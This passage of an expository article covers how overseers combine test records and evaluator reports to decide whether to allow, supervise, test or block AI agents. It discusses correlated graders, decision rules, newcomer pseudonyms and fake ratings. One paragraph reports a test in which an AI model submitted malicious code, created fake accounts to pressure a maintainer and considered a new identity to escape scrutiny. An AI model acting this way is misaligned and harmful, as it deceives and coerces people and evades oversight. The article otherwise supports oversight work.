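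If G listens only to A and weights the report by b, it gets (0.49, 0.07, 0.44). If it fuses all six reports as if they were independent, it gets (0.76, 0.11, 0.13). This fused opinion is equivalent to about 13 tests, so it is less uncertain than A's own opinion, which is equivalent to only eight. These numbers assume that each agent fuses what it has heard before passing it on. Treating all 32 paths from A to G separately would lower the uncertainty to 0.08. If reports can return to their origin, the agents keep growing more certain without any new evidence.

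AI graders can produce the same effect without communicating. Suppose five graders built on the same base model each check the same eight repairs and approve all of them. Adding the counts gives 40 successes and an opinion of about (0.95, 0, 0.05). An overseer who requires an uncertainty of at most 0.1 would accept the agent, although it has attempted only eight tasks. Averaging instead gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), which reflects the correct number of tasks. Even this opinion is too confident if the graders tend to miss the same errors, because all five may have approved the same faulty repair.

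A shared test suite causes a related problem, even if the graders are excellent. Five laboratories that run the same eight tasks learn a lot about those tasks but little about the agent's success on other bugs. They can repeat each task to measure how much results vary between runs, but they need new tasks to find out whether the suite was representative.

Shared errors also limit how much additional graders can contribute. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula by Clemen and Winkler for sources with normally distributed errors. If the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

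k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five graders are worth 1.7 independent graders, and a hundred are worth just under two.

When reports overlap only partly, Jøsang and colleagues average the shared evidence and add the rest. If two testers each saw eight passes and four of the tests were the same, the total is 4 shared passes plus 4 more from each tester, or 12, so u is 0.14. Adding all the results would give 0.11, and averaging them all would give 0.20. This method requires knowing how much the tests overlap. The simplest way to find out is to store an identifier for each test, which also lets the overseer remove duplicates.

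Pairwise estimates of overlap aren't always enough. Tammet and colleagues simulated three chains of reasoning. The first and second shared one item of evidence, and the second and third shared another. The probability that at least one chain held was 0.898. Combining the chains two at a time gave 0.832, because the intermediate result no longer showed which items it depended on.

A common remedy with language models is to instruct them to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models, using 2,976 artificial cases in which the right probability was known. Each case had two sources that issued three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The models were also told how strongly errors within a source were correlated.

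Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their correlation is 0, 1.7 if it is 0.3, and one if it is 1. Ignoring the shared source when reports are correlated therefore creates false certainty. Counting each source once is right for exact copies, but otherwise it discards evidence and leaves too much ignorance. When the correlation was 0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the correlation was 0 and reduced it by 0.030 when it was 1.

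### When disagreement should lower trust in a source

Fusion so far has left the overseer's trust in the sources alone. But if two evaluators contradict each other, at least one may be unreliable. Jøsang and colleagues propose trust revision, in which the overseer lowers its trust in the sources according to how much they disagree and then fuses the reports again. After discounting, the degree of conflict between two reports is

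|P₁ − P₂| · (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

so reports with high uncertainty can differ without causing much conflict. The first source's share of the blame is u₁/(u₁ + u₂), which means that the more uncertain report costs its source more trust. If x is this share times the degree of conflict, the overseer's opinion of the source changes from (b, d, u) to

(b − bx, d + (1 − d)x, u − ux)

Belief and uncertainty both shrink, and disbelief grows. This turns ignorance about a source into distrust, even though nobody has checked whether its report was true.

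An ordinary probability calculation can justify this. Suppose an evaluator with no record is certain that a worker is reliable, and an evaluator whose eight recommendations were all correct is certain that the worker is not. With base rates of 0.5 and weighting by P, the overseer's opinion of the untested evaluator changes from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.26, 0.74), and its P falls from 0.50 to 0.37. If exactly one of the two evaluators is right, the untested one is wrong with probability 0.9. Counting this as 0.9 of a failure and 0.1 of a success also gives 0.37.

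The result is different when both evaluators are untested. Trust revision lowers P from 0.50 to 0.47 for each of them. But if each was as likely to be wrong as right, their disagreement is no evidence against either, so P should stay at 0.50. With a base rate of 0.9, the overseer had good reason to expect agreement, so some loss of trust makes sense. The probability calculation lowers P to 0.77, while trust revision lowers it to 0.57. Conflict therefore justifies distrust of an untested source if a source with a good record contradicts it or, to a lesser extent, if the base rate was high. Otherwise, the overseer should keep recording ignorance rather than distrust, and check who was right.

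Reports can also conflict when both sources are reliable. Jøsang and colleagues mention short samples of random events and systems that change over time as possible causes. Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two testers who saw two successes in eight and eight in eight. If the true success rate was the same for both, they would split their ten successes this unevenly less than 1% of the time. But one may have tested the agent on a different programming language or tested a newer version of it. In that case both reports are accurate, and the overseer should keep them separate instead of fusing them or distrusting a tester.

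In simulations by Jøsang and colleagues, the size of a revision correlated at 0.33 with the error in the revised source's report. The method worked best when it compared an advisor who was right 10% of the time with one who was right 90% of the time. In such pairs, the correlation was 0.77 for the bad advisor's revisions and −0.05 for the good advisor's.

Double counting makes this worse. If nine graders share a base model and a tenth uses a different one, the nine can look like overwhelming evidence against the tenth. Cumulative fusion gives their joint report very little uncertainty, so almost all the loss of trust falls on the tenth grader, even though it may be the only independent check. The overseer should therefore group related sources before revising trust in any of them.

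### Which rule suits which situation

Tammet and colleagues compared rules for combining two single probabilities. They worked out when each rule is exactly right, then measured how much worse it does in other cases. The table shows the results some of the rules give for reports of 0.3 and 0.8.

| How the reports arose | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They describe two equally likely cases, and only one applies | Average the probabilities | 0.55 |
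| Both sources exaggerate, doubling the logarithm of the odds | Average the logarithms of the odds | 0.57 |
| The sources have independent evidence about one case and the same prior of 0.5 | Multiply the odds | 0.63 |
| They are the chances of two attempts, one success is enough, and the stronger attempt solves everything the weaker one does | Take the higher probability | 0.80 |
| The same, but the two attempts fail independently | 1 − (0.7 × 0.2) | 0.86 |

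The methods were compared by the growth lost by someone who bets according to the combined probability, where one bit of growth doubles the money. With independent evidence, multiplying the odds gained 0.415 bits per round and averaging gained 0.326. With two possible cases, averaging gained 0.060 bits and multiplying lost 0.025. When the sources shared part of their evidence, even the best fixed weighting of the two reports fell 0.044 bits short of the ideal.

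Measuring only accuracy would have hidden much of this. If a system sends an answer for review whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5, the first three rules in the table always lead to the same decision. When the evidence was independent and a review cost a fifth as much as a missed fault, averaging had an avoidable cost of 0.182 per case, compared with a minimum of 0.165.

The experiments assume that the overseer knows how the reports arose, which is often the hardest part in practice. The rules also take only single probabilities. When the odds are multiplied, a report of 0.5 therefore leaves a report of 0.9 unchanged, whether the 0.5 comes from New's record or Mixed's. That is right for New, whose record is empty, but if Mixed's record and Good's describe the same agent, adding the counts lowers P from 0.90 to 0.72.

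Tammet and colleagues give an example with two evaluation runs. A model failed 12 of 20 tasks in one run and 18 of 20 in the other. If the tasks were all different, the counts should be added, which gives 30 failures in 40. If the tasks may overlap, averaging the counts to 15 in 20 avoids double counting. The failure rate is 75% either way, but u is 0.05 when the counts are added and 0.09 when they are averaged, so a score that reports only the rate doesn't show which method was used.

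### Results with language models

*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) uses cumulative fusion to find unsupported statements in 1,350 answers from three language models. The method forms three opinions about each link between concepts in an answer, based on the model's confidence, whether the source text supports the link, and whether ten newly generated answers agree with it. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the link, the method adds uncertainty instead of disbelief.

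The fused score ranked a wrong link above a correct one 79.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a plain average of the same three signals. For individual concepts, the plain average did better by one percentage point. Kaman also replaced each opinion's uncertainty with a constant while keeping its projected probability. This lowered the rate by 1.5 points for links and 1.2 for concepts, which is direct evidence that it helps to account for how much evidence is behind a signal, though the effect is small. Cumulative fusion assumes that the opinions are independent, but two of the three use the same ten generated answers. Ranking tests are a weak check on the resulting overconfidence.

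Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, used Dempster's rule in debates between language models. Their system selects which other models each debater should listen to and sets how varied its next answer should be. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 72.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative, and 73.7% on four question-answering tests, compared with 68.2%. Accuracy fell when they replaced Dempster's rule with a plain average, but the choice of which models to listen to had the largest effect. The evidence was also based on how similar the debaters' answers were, not on whether they were correct. The results therefore support the system as a whole more than the use of Dempster's rule to judge reliability.

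Other designers avoid the rule because of its independence assumption. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system that checks reports from AI agents investigating computer failures. Kamelhar rejects full Dempster–Shafer combination because the outputs of tools used in one investigation are not independent. The system calculates a weighted score and orders a new investigation if the score is below 0.65. A report that contains no claims gets 0.5, so the system orders a new investigation, as it would for a report whose claims have poor support.

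A later step can also remove the ignorance that fusion preserved. *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) fuses several agents' opinions about a possible collaborator, each with its own uncertainty. It then divides the remaining uncertainty equally among the trust levels, as in Smets's pignistic probability, and averages the levels into a single score, so an untested collaborator again gets the same score as a mediocre one.

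## Choosing whether to allow, supervise, test or block an agent

Whether an overseer should let an agent work alone depends on the agent's record and on what its successes and failures are worth. Suppose a repaired bug is worth 1, a botched repair that nobody catches costs 4, and blocking the agent is worth 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, letting it work alone is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

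This is positive only if p is above 0.8. The table applies the formula to the four agents, with a base rate of 0.5 for P and k = 2 for the intervals.

| Agent | P | Average value of allowing | Probability interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0 to 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −2 | −1 |
| Failing | 0.30 | −2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3 | −2 |
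| Good | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

An overseer who decides by the average allows Good and blocks the other three agents. New and Mixed have the same average, which is correct for a single task, as in Pearl's example of the gambler's coin.

### Rules for choosing with an interval

An overseer who has only an interval needs another rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several. The most cautious is Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which chooses the option with the highest worst-case average. If one of the four agents has to do the job, this rule ranks New last, at −4, behind Failing at −3. If the overseer can also block, this order doesn't matter, because blocking is worth 0 and beats all three weaker agents. The opposite rule, Γ-maximax, chooses the option with the highest best-case average. It ranks New equal to Good and would allow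 any untested agent.

E-admissibility keeps every option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. It keeps both allowing and blocking for New, because the agent's success rate could be above or below 0.8. It keeps only blocking for Mixed and Failing, and only allowing for Good. This rule treats New differently from Mixed and Failing, but the overseer still has to decide what to do with New.

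Maximality is more lenient because it drops an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. Suppose a person can check each repair and catch every failure, at a cost of 0.85 per task. Supervised work is then worth p − 0.85. It beats blocking if p is above 0.85 and beats unsupervised work if p is below about 0.79, so it never beats both. For New, E-admissibility therefore rules out supervision, but maximality keeps it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that maximality always keeps every option that E-admissibility keeps.

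Troffaes compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin selects the bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, even though for every probability in the range some other bet has a higher average payoff. E-admissibility keeps three other bets, and maximality keeps those three plus the one that always pays 2.35. Troffaes points out that narrowing the range can only shorten the lists that E-admissibility and maximality give, whereas Γ-maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance.

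The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst and the best case. If the worst case has weight w, New is worth

−4w + (1 − w) = 1 − 5w

so the overseer allows New if w is below 0.2. At w = 0.5 New ties with Mixed, and above 0.75 it ranks below Failing. With these payoffs, Hurwicz's rule gives the same values as an ordinary average with a base rate of 1 − w. Choosing a degree of pessimism is then the same as choosing a base rate, except that a company can estimate a base rate from its records on similar agents.

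### The Wilson lower bound

Statisticians have their own version of the cautious choice. Edwin Wilson's formula from 1927 gives a range of success rates that are reasonably consistent with a record, and a cautious overseer uses the lower end. With n tests and z = 1.96 for a 95% range, this is

(r + z²/2 − z·√(rs/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

The Wilson bound is the cautious score that the shared-memory system from the first section uses for high-stakes decisions, and it puts Failing at 0.07. It gives no result for New, but rs/n approaches 0 as n does, so the natural value to fill in for rs/n is 0, which makes the bound 0 too. The Wilson bound therefore puts New below Failing, as Γ-maximin does.

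When an agent has passed every test, the bound simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), which is Walley's lower bound with k = 3.84. The table shows how many tests in a row an agent must pass before each method puts it above 0.8. It also shows how likely agents with true success rates of 0.95 and 0.7 are to do this at the first attempt. The first agent earns 0.75 per task, and the second loses 0.5.

| Method | Passes needed in a row | Chance if the true rate is 0.95 | Chance if the true rate is 0.7 |
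|---|---|---|---|
| P with a base rate of 0.5 | 4 | 81% | 24% |
| Walley's lower bound, k = 2 | 9 | 63% | 4% |
| Wilson lower bound | 16 | 44% | 0.3% |

The Wilson bound rejects nearly all the agents that would lose money, but also more than half of the excellent ones at the first attempt. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on how many applicants of each kind there are, which is not part of the bound's calculation.

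### What more tests are worth

Suppose the overseer can give New eight more tests before deciding whether to allow it. If every success rate is initially equally plausible, each number of passes from 0 to 8 has a probability of 1/9. After eight passes, the average success rate is 9/10 and allowing New is worth 0.5 per use. After seven passes, the average is 0.8 and allowing New is worth the same as blocking it. With fewer passes, blocking is better. The tests are therefore worth 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.056 per later use, or about 5.6 over 100 uses, before subtracting their cost.

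If the overseer always runs all eight tests, they can pay up to 0.7 for each. But one failure settles the decision, so they can stop testing at the first one. They then run 2.7 tests on average and can pay up to about 2 for each.

The same eight tests are worth nothing for Mixed, because the overseer would block it whatever the results. Even eight passes would raise its average only to 13/18, or 0.72. Mixed would need 16 passes in a row to get above 0.8, which has about a 1 in 420 chance of happening.

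| Agent | Average after eight more passes | Chance of eight more passes | Value of eight tests over 100 uses | Value of knowing the exact success rate over 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.90 | 11% | 5.6 | 10 |
| Mixed | 0.72 | 2% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failing | 0.61 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Good | 0.94 | 53% | 2.1 | 5.4 |

The last column shows that the gap between New and Mixed doesn't depend on the choice of eight tests. Even a perfect measurement of Mixed's success rate would be worth only 0.4. Testing Good has some value because the results could show that the overseer should block it after all.

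None of these values is negative, because free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with precise probabilities, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?* that evidence lets people choose the best option for each possible result, instead of the one option that is best on average across all of them. Evidence is worth nothing only if the same option is best whatever the result, as blocking is for Mixed.

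For someone who maximizes expected value, the difference between ignorance and a mixed record matters when they can still gather evidence and use it in later decisions. EA Forum's *Value of information* similarly states that information is usually worth more when current beliefs are less resilient, meaning more likely to change with new evidence.

The least known agent isn't always the best one to test. An agent that has passed three tests out of three has a P of exactly 0.8, right at the threshold, so even one more result can change the decision. Eight more tests of it are worth about 26 over 100 uses, almost five times as much as for New, even though its uncertainty is lower (0.4 instead of 1).

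Three tests of New are worth nothing, because even three passes only bring it to 0.8, but four tests are worth 3.3. An overseer who tries a few tests and sees no benefit may have run too few.

The base rate has an even larger effect. Eight tests of New are worth 0.3 over 100 uses if the base rate is 0.2, but about 42 if it is 0.8. So it makes sense to find out how similar agents have done before running many tests of a new one.

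By contrast, an overseer who uses Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their worst case, will never pay to test New. The set of probabilities for New includes base rates arbitrarily close to 0, under which New will almost certainly fail and testing it wastes money. If the overseer never lets New work either, New will never build up a record, and the overseer will never learn enough about it to become less cautious.

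### Learning from supervised work

Supervised work can provide evidence while the agent does useful work. Suppose checking a repair costs 0.6 instead of 0.85 and still catches every failure. Supervised work is then worth p − 0.6, so blocking is best when p is below 0.6, supervision is best between 0.6 and 0.85, and unsupervised work is best above 0.85.

New and Mixed each lose 0.1 per supervised task on average, so an overseer who ignores the evidence from those tasks would block both. But supervising either agent for eight tasks loses only 0.8 and gives the overseer eight results. For New, these results are worth 8.9 over the next 100 uses, up from 5.6 in the earlier calculation, because an agent that passes six or seven of the eight tasks is now good enough to keep under supervision. For Mixed, they are worth about 0.85, barely more than the 0.8 lost. A supervised trial is therefore clearly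 worthwhile for New but hardly matters for Mixed.

These figures assume that the checker never misses a failure and that New works equally well with and without a checker. If the checker misses one failure in ten, New loses 0.3 per task instead of 0.1, and the missed failures go into its record as successes. Supervision prevents losses only if the checker can step in before the damage happens. A person who reviews an agent's payments after the money has left the account only collects evidence.

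### When a failure is too costly to risk

Learning from real work stops making sense when a single failure does great harm. If a failure does L times as much harm as a success does good, instead of 4 times, the agent must succeed with a probability above L/(L + 1). With a flat starting curve, it needs L passes in a row to reach that threshold. Walley's lower bound with k = 2 requires more than 2L, and the Wilson bound more than 3.84L. When L is 10,000, the three methods require 10,000, about 20,000 and about 38,400 tests without a failure.

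The agent can't collect these results in live use. With a flat starting curve, knowing New's exact success rate would be worth only 0.00005 per use, or 50 over a million uses, while a single failure in learning it would lose 10,000. In that case, both New and Failing should stay out of live use. Testing New can still be worthwhile in a simulation or with its permissions removed, where failures do no harm.

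*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly asks for more evidence where the risk is greater, and prefers results from different methods that support one another. Good results from two methods that cover different kinds of input don't confirm each other, so the paper would accept them only for lower-risk uses. It allows data from live operation to add confidence but warns against carrying too much risk into a live system.

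Adding tests also can't make up for a poor match between the tests and the real job. Ten thousand passes on small repairs are weak evidence about an agent that will control a power plant. For such uses, the overseer may do better to reduce the harm a failure can do, for example by limiting what the agent can change or making its actions reversible. Reducing L from 10,000 to 100 also reduces the number of flawless tests needed by a factor of 100.

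### Elga's argument for precise probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never use probability intervals at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on the same claim, which here can be that New will repair its next bug:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if New succeeds and wins 15 dollars if it fails.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if New succeeds and loses 10 dollars if it fails.

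Someone who cares only about money knows about both bets in advance. They are offered A and, right afterward, B, and learn nothing about New in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of 5 dollars, so rejecting both is a mistake. A person with a precise probability of success never makes that mistake, because A is attractive below 0.6 and B is attractive above 0.4, so at least one bet is always attractive. But for someone with the interval 0 to 1, a rule like E-admissibility makes each bet optional, so they may reject both.

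Elga considers several ways to repair this and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval. But the interval was used because the evidence doesn't support any exact number, and it would be strange if the same evidence supported an exact price. Another is to narrow the interval after each choice, so that someone who rejects A comes to think that New will probably succeed, but turning down a bet is not evidence about New.

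A third repair requires people to keep their choices consistent, so that anyone who rejects A must accept B. Elga objects that B has the same possible payoffs after someone rejects A as it would if nobody had offered A. A person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

The argument fails against Γ-maximin, as Chandler shows in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Suppose someone with the interval 0 to 1 follows this rule, judging options by their worst case, and thinks ahead. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because accepting both guarantees 5 dollars while stopping at A could lose 10. If they reject A, they will also reject B and gain nothing. They therefore accept both bets. Elga (2012) concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Chandler also proves that E-admissibility and maximality can permit rejecting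 both bets, even for people who think ahead.

However, Γ-maximin has a different flaw. It sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns that hold ten marbles each. Half of the twenty marbles are black and half are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1 on average. But once people learn which urn was selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone who goes by the worst case will refuse the bet. Knowing this in advance, they would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

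A report from an unknown evaluator can cause this same dilation, and an overseer who uses Γ-maximin could turn down such a report for the same reason. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which keeps every option that no alternative clearly beats. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. But defenders of intervals don't agree on a decision rule, and Bradley concludes that the search for an adequate one is not over.

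Elga's argument identifies a practical risk. If a company's rule permits either allowing or blocking untested agents, employees may decide cases differently, and their combined decisions may leave the company certain to be worse off. The company can avoid this by writing down how to decide such cases. Elga's objection to requiring consistency is weaker here, because a company has reasons to be consistent beyond the payoffs of its next decision, such as letting staff and auditors predict what it will do.

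If Elga is right, overseers shouldn't base decisions on intervals, but they should still keep the test counts, because his conclusion doesn't imply that one trust score is enough. Someone with a precise Beta curve gives both New and Mixed a probability of 0.5 and accepts at least one of Elga's bets, but still has good reason to test New and not Mixed.

### Comparing an opinion with a required trust level

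Car makers have a method for deciding when a vehicle may act on information from other sources. *Automotive Trust Models* (Kargl, 2022) gives the example of a control unit that receives instructions from a parking assistant. The method represents the components and their trust relationships as a network, uses subjective logic to calculate an actual trust level, and checks whether this level reaches the required one.

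This comparison is also central to 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an industry association for connected cars. The method comes from the research project CONNECT. According to CCAM, a European partnership for automated driving, the method considers evidence, operational needs and safety requirements, and the white paper applies it to automated emergency braking. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CONNECT's software also updates vehicles' trust scores with evidence collected while they are running.

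An opinion consists of several numbers, so it matters which of them the overseer compares with the required level. If they compare P with 0.8, they block New and Mixed for the same reason. If they compare b with 0.8, they are using Walley's lower bound, which ranks New below Failing. Comparing both b and d keeps ignorance separate from distrust:

- If b is above 0.8, allow the agent to work alone.
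- If d is above 0.2, block it. Even if all the uncertainty counted in its favor, it would still be below 0.8.
- Otherwise, test or supervise it.

Under this rule, the overseer blocks Mixed (d = 0.4) and Failing (d = 0.6) and tests New. Good has a b of exactly 0.8, so it needs one more pass before it can work alone. The overseer lets an agent work alone if its probability interval lies entirely above 0.8, blocks it if the interval lies entirely below, and tests it if the interval lies on both sides.

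The rule is simple enough to automate, but it is only a shortcut for calculating what tests are worth. It leaves out what a test costs and how often the company will use the agent. An agent needed only once isn't worth eight tests, however uncertain its record is. The results also depend on the constant c. With c = 20 instead of 2, Mixed has a d of only 0.14, so the rule would recommend more tests.

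The trust model TRAVOS has a separate requirement for the amount of evidence. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) explains that TRAVOS calculates how much confidence a trust value deserves, given an acceptable error. If the confidence is below a set minimum, TRAVOS asks other agents about their experience. One way to measure this confidence is the probability that the true success rate is within the acceptable error of the average. With an error of 0.2, that probability is 0.40 for New, 0.80 for Mixed, 0.86 for Failing and 0.96 for Good, so a minimum of 0.75 would lead TRAVOS to ask only about New.

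Cerutti and colleagues' paper is mainly about how to adjust an opinion when circumstances change. Their example is a military analyst who relies on a sensor that sometimes fails. If the sensor has just had maintenance, its past record is a good guide. If its failures usually follow sandstorms and there has just been one, the analyst should expect bad data. If the sensor is in enemy territory, where someone may be tampering with it, the analyst doesn't know what to expect.

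Cerutti and colleagues combine the opinion based on the record with a second opinion, which expresses confidence that the record applies, instead of changing the required trust level in each case. They require the result to equal the original opinion when the second opinion is full confidence, (0, 1, 0) when it is full disbelief and (0, 0, 1) when it is full uncertainty. They also require that the final belief never exceed the original. They find that none of subjective logic's existing operations meets all four requirements, so they define a new one that multiplies the two beliefs. The belief this removes becomes disbelief or uncertainty, depending on which of the two caused the lack of confidence.

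Suppose Good earned its record in one programming language and now has to repair bugs in another. If the overseer's confidence that the record applies is (0.5, 0, 0.5), the new operation gives (0.4, 0, 0.6), the same as weighting the record by 0.5. But if the confidence is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the new operation gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). P then falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and the overseer blocks Good under the rule above. Weighting the record by 0.5 would still give (0.4, 0, 0.6), with a P of 0.70, and the overseer would run more tests instead.

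Blocking is the right response if similar agents usually fail in the new language, as the sensor does after a sandstorm. But an overseer might also express disbelief because they are sure that Good's record is irrelevant to the new language. In that case they don't know how Good will do there, and recording disbelief would block an agent that nobody has tested there. The overseer should record uncertainty instead and test Good in the new language.

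## New identities, changed models and tests that agents recognise

Testing is worthwhile for New but not for Failing, so Failing's operator, the person or company that runs it, has a reason to bring it back under a new name. The overseer then sees an agent without a record and may give it a trial that Failing would not have got.

Agents can also create identities for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to the trade publication Forkast, the agent also considered adopting a new identity when its code came under public scrutiny.

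### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model how easy name changes affect cooperation. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the history of every name, but players can change their names for free, and anyone who does looks exactly like a newcomer.

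If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and defect only against someone who broke the rule in the previous round. With free names this rule fails, because a player can defect, gain the extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

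Friedman and Resnick's solution is that newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. A veteran who breaks the rule gains 1 immediately but has to start again as a newcomer, which costs 2 whenever another veteran defects against them. They also lose the chance to exploit newcomers in that round. In a large population with few mistakes, the gain and the expected loss are equal if veterans defect against newcomers with probability

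1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

When a tenth of the players leave each round, this is 0.58. The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Veterans have to be better off than newcomers, or nobody would protect a good reputation. The most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Giving newcomers only low-stakes work is less efficient in the model, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

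Real communities have similar customs. When strangers traded cards from the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. An AI agent's operator could pay dues by discounting the agent's first jobs or paying for its testing.

In the model, all players are equally able to behave well, and reputation only motivates them to do so. The threat of a bad record won't improve an agent that does repairs badly because it lacks the ability, though dues can still discourage its operator from entering it repeatedly. Low-stakes trials are also less wasteful for AI agents than in the model, because they show how able a newcomer is.

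### Suspicion as a base rate

An overseer can express suspicion of newcomers through the base rate. Suppose returning failures, which succeed 30% of the time, make up a share q of newcomers, and the rest succeed 70% of the time. The average newcomer's success rate is then

a = 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

The base rate is 0.7 if no newcomers are returning failures, 0.5 if half are, and 0.3 if all are. In all three cases u stays at 1, because nobody has tested this agent. The overseer can estimate q, the share of newcomers that are returning failures, from how earlier newcomers turned out. For example, if they succeeded 58% of the time, q was about 0.3.

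Recording the suspicion as disbelief would be unfair to good newcomers. Suppose the overseer starts every newcomer with Failing's record of two successes and six failures. With a base rate of 0.3, a good newcomer that then passes eight tests in a row gets a projected probability of 0.59. It would get 0.86 if it started with the vacuous opinion and the same base rate.

However, a lower base rate doesn't stop failing agents from returning under new names. An agent that has passed r of n tests has a projected probability of (r + 2a)/(n + 2), where a is the base rate. This is below a, the score of a newcomer, whenever the agent's pass rate r/n is below a. An agent with a pass rate of 0.3 therefore gains from a new name as long as the base rate is above 0.3, and it stays above 0.3 until every newcomer is a returning failure. As more failing agents return, the base rate also falls for honest newcomers.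 To stop these returns, the overseer has to make new names costly or hard to get.

### Fees and permanent names

The simplest cost is an entry fee, but a fee that is trivial for one operator can be prohibitive for another. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters 100 times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee high enough to stop the rich from defecting would cost the poor more than they gain from 100 rounds of cooperation, so they would never join.

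Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for each area of activity, such as an auction site. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat those names as untrustworthy, so everyone has a reason to take the permanent one. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature keeps even the intermediary from knowing which name belongs to whom. The intermediary signs each name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside and so mark the letter it contains.

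This system depends on people being hard to duplicate. Anyone can copy an AI agent, so the permanent name has to belong to the operator. Even then, a company can set up a subsidiary or borrow someone else's identity. It is also unclear who would issue the names. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, and lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

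### Agents with ratings but no valid evidence

ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for recording the identities and ratings of AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

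The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by creating a new account. To find such reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers with the same original funder as probably belonging to one party and removed all their ratings.

| Blockchain | Rated agents | Reviewers | Share of reviewers flagged | Share of rated agents left with no valid feedback |
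|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

On two of the three blockchains, most rated agents were in fact unknown. If an agent has eight positive ratings and all of them are fake, the opinion about it should change from (0.8, 0, 0.2) to the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1), not to disbelief. Fake praise is not evidence that the agent does bad work, and a competitor could have posted the ratings to discredit it.

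Fake ratings can also make an unknown agent look distrusted. Among agents that kept some valid feedback, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

A shared funder doesn't prove that reviewers are working together, since a cryptocurrency exchange or an employer can be the first to fund many unrelated people. But other evidence also suggests the ratings are weak. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind that agents there usually accept. The largest groups of flagged reviewers also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels.

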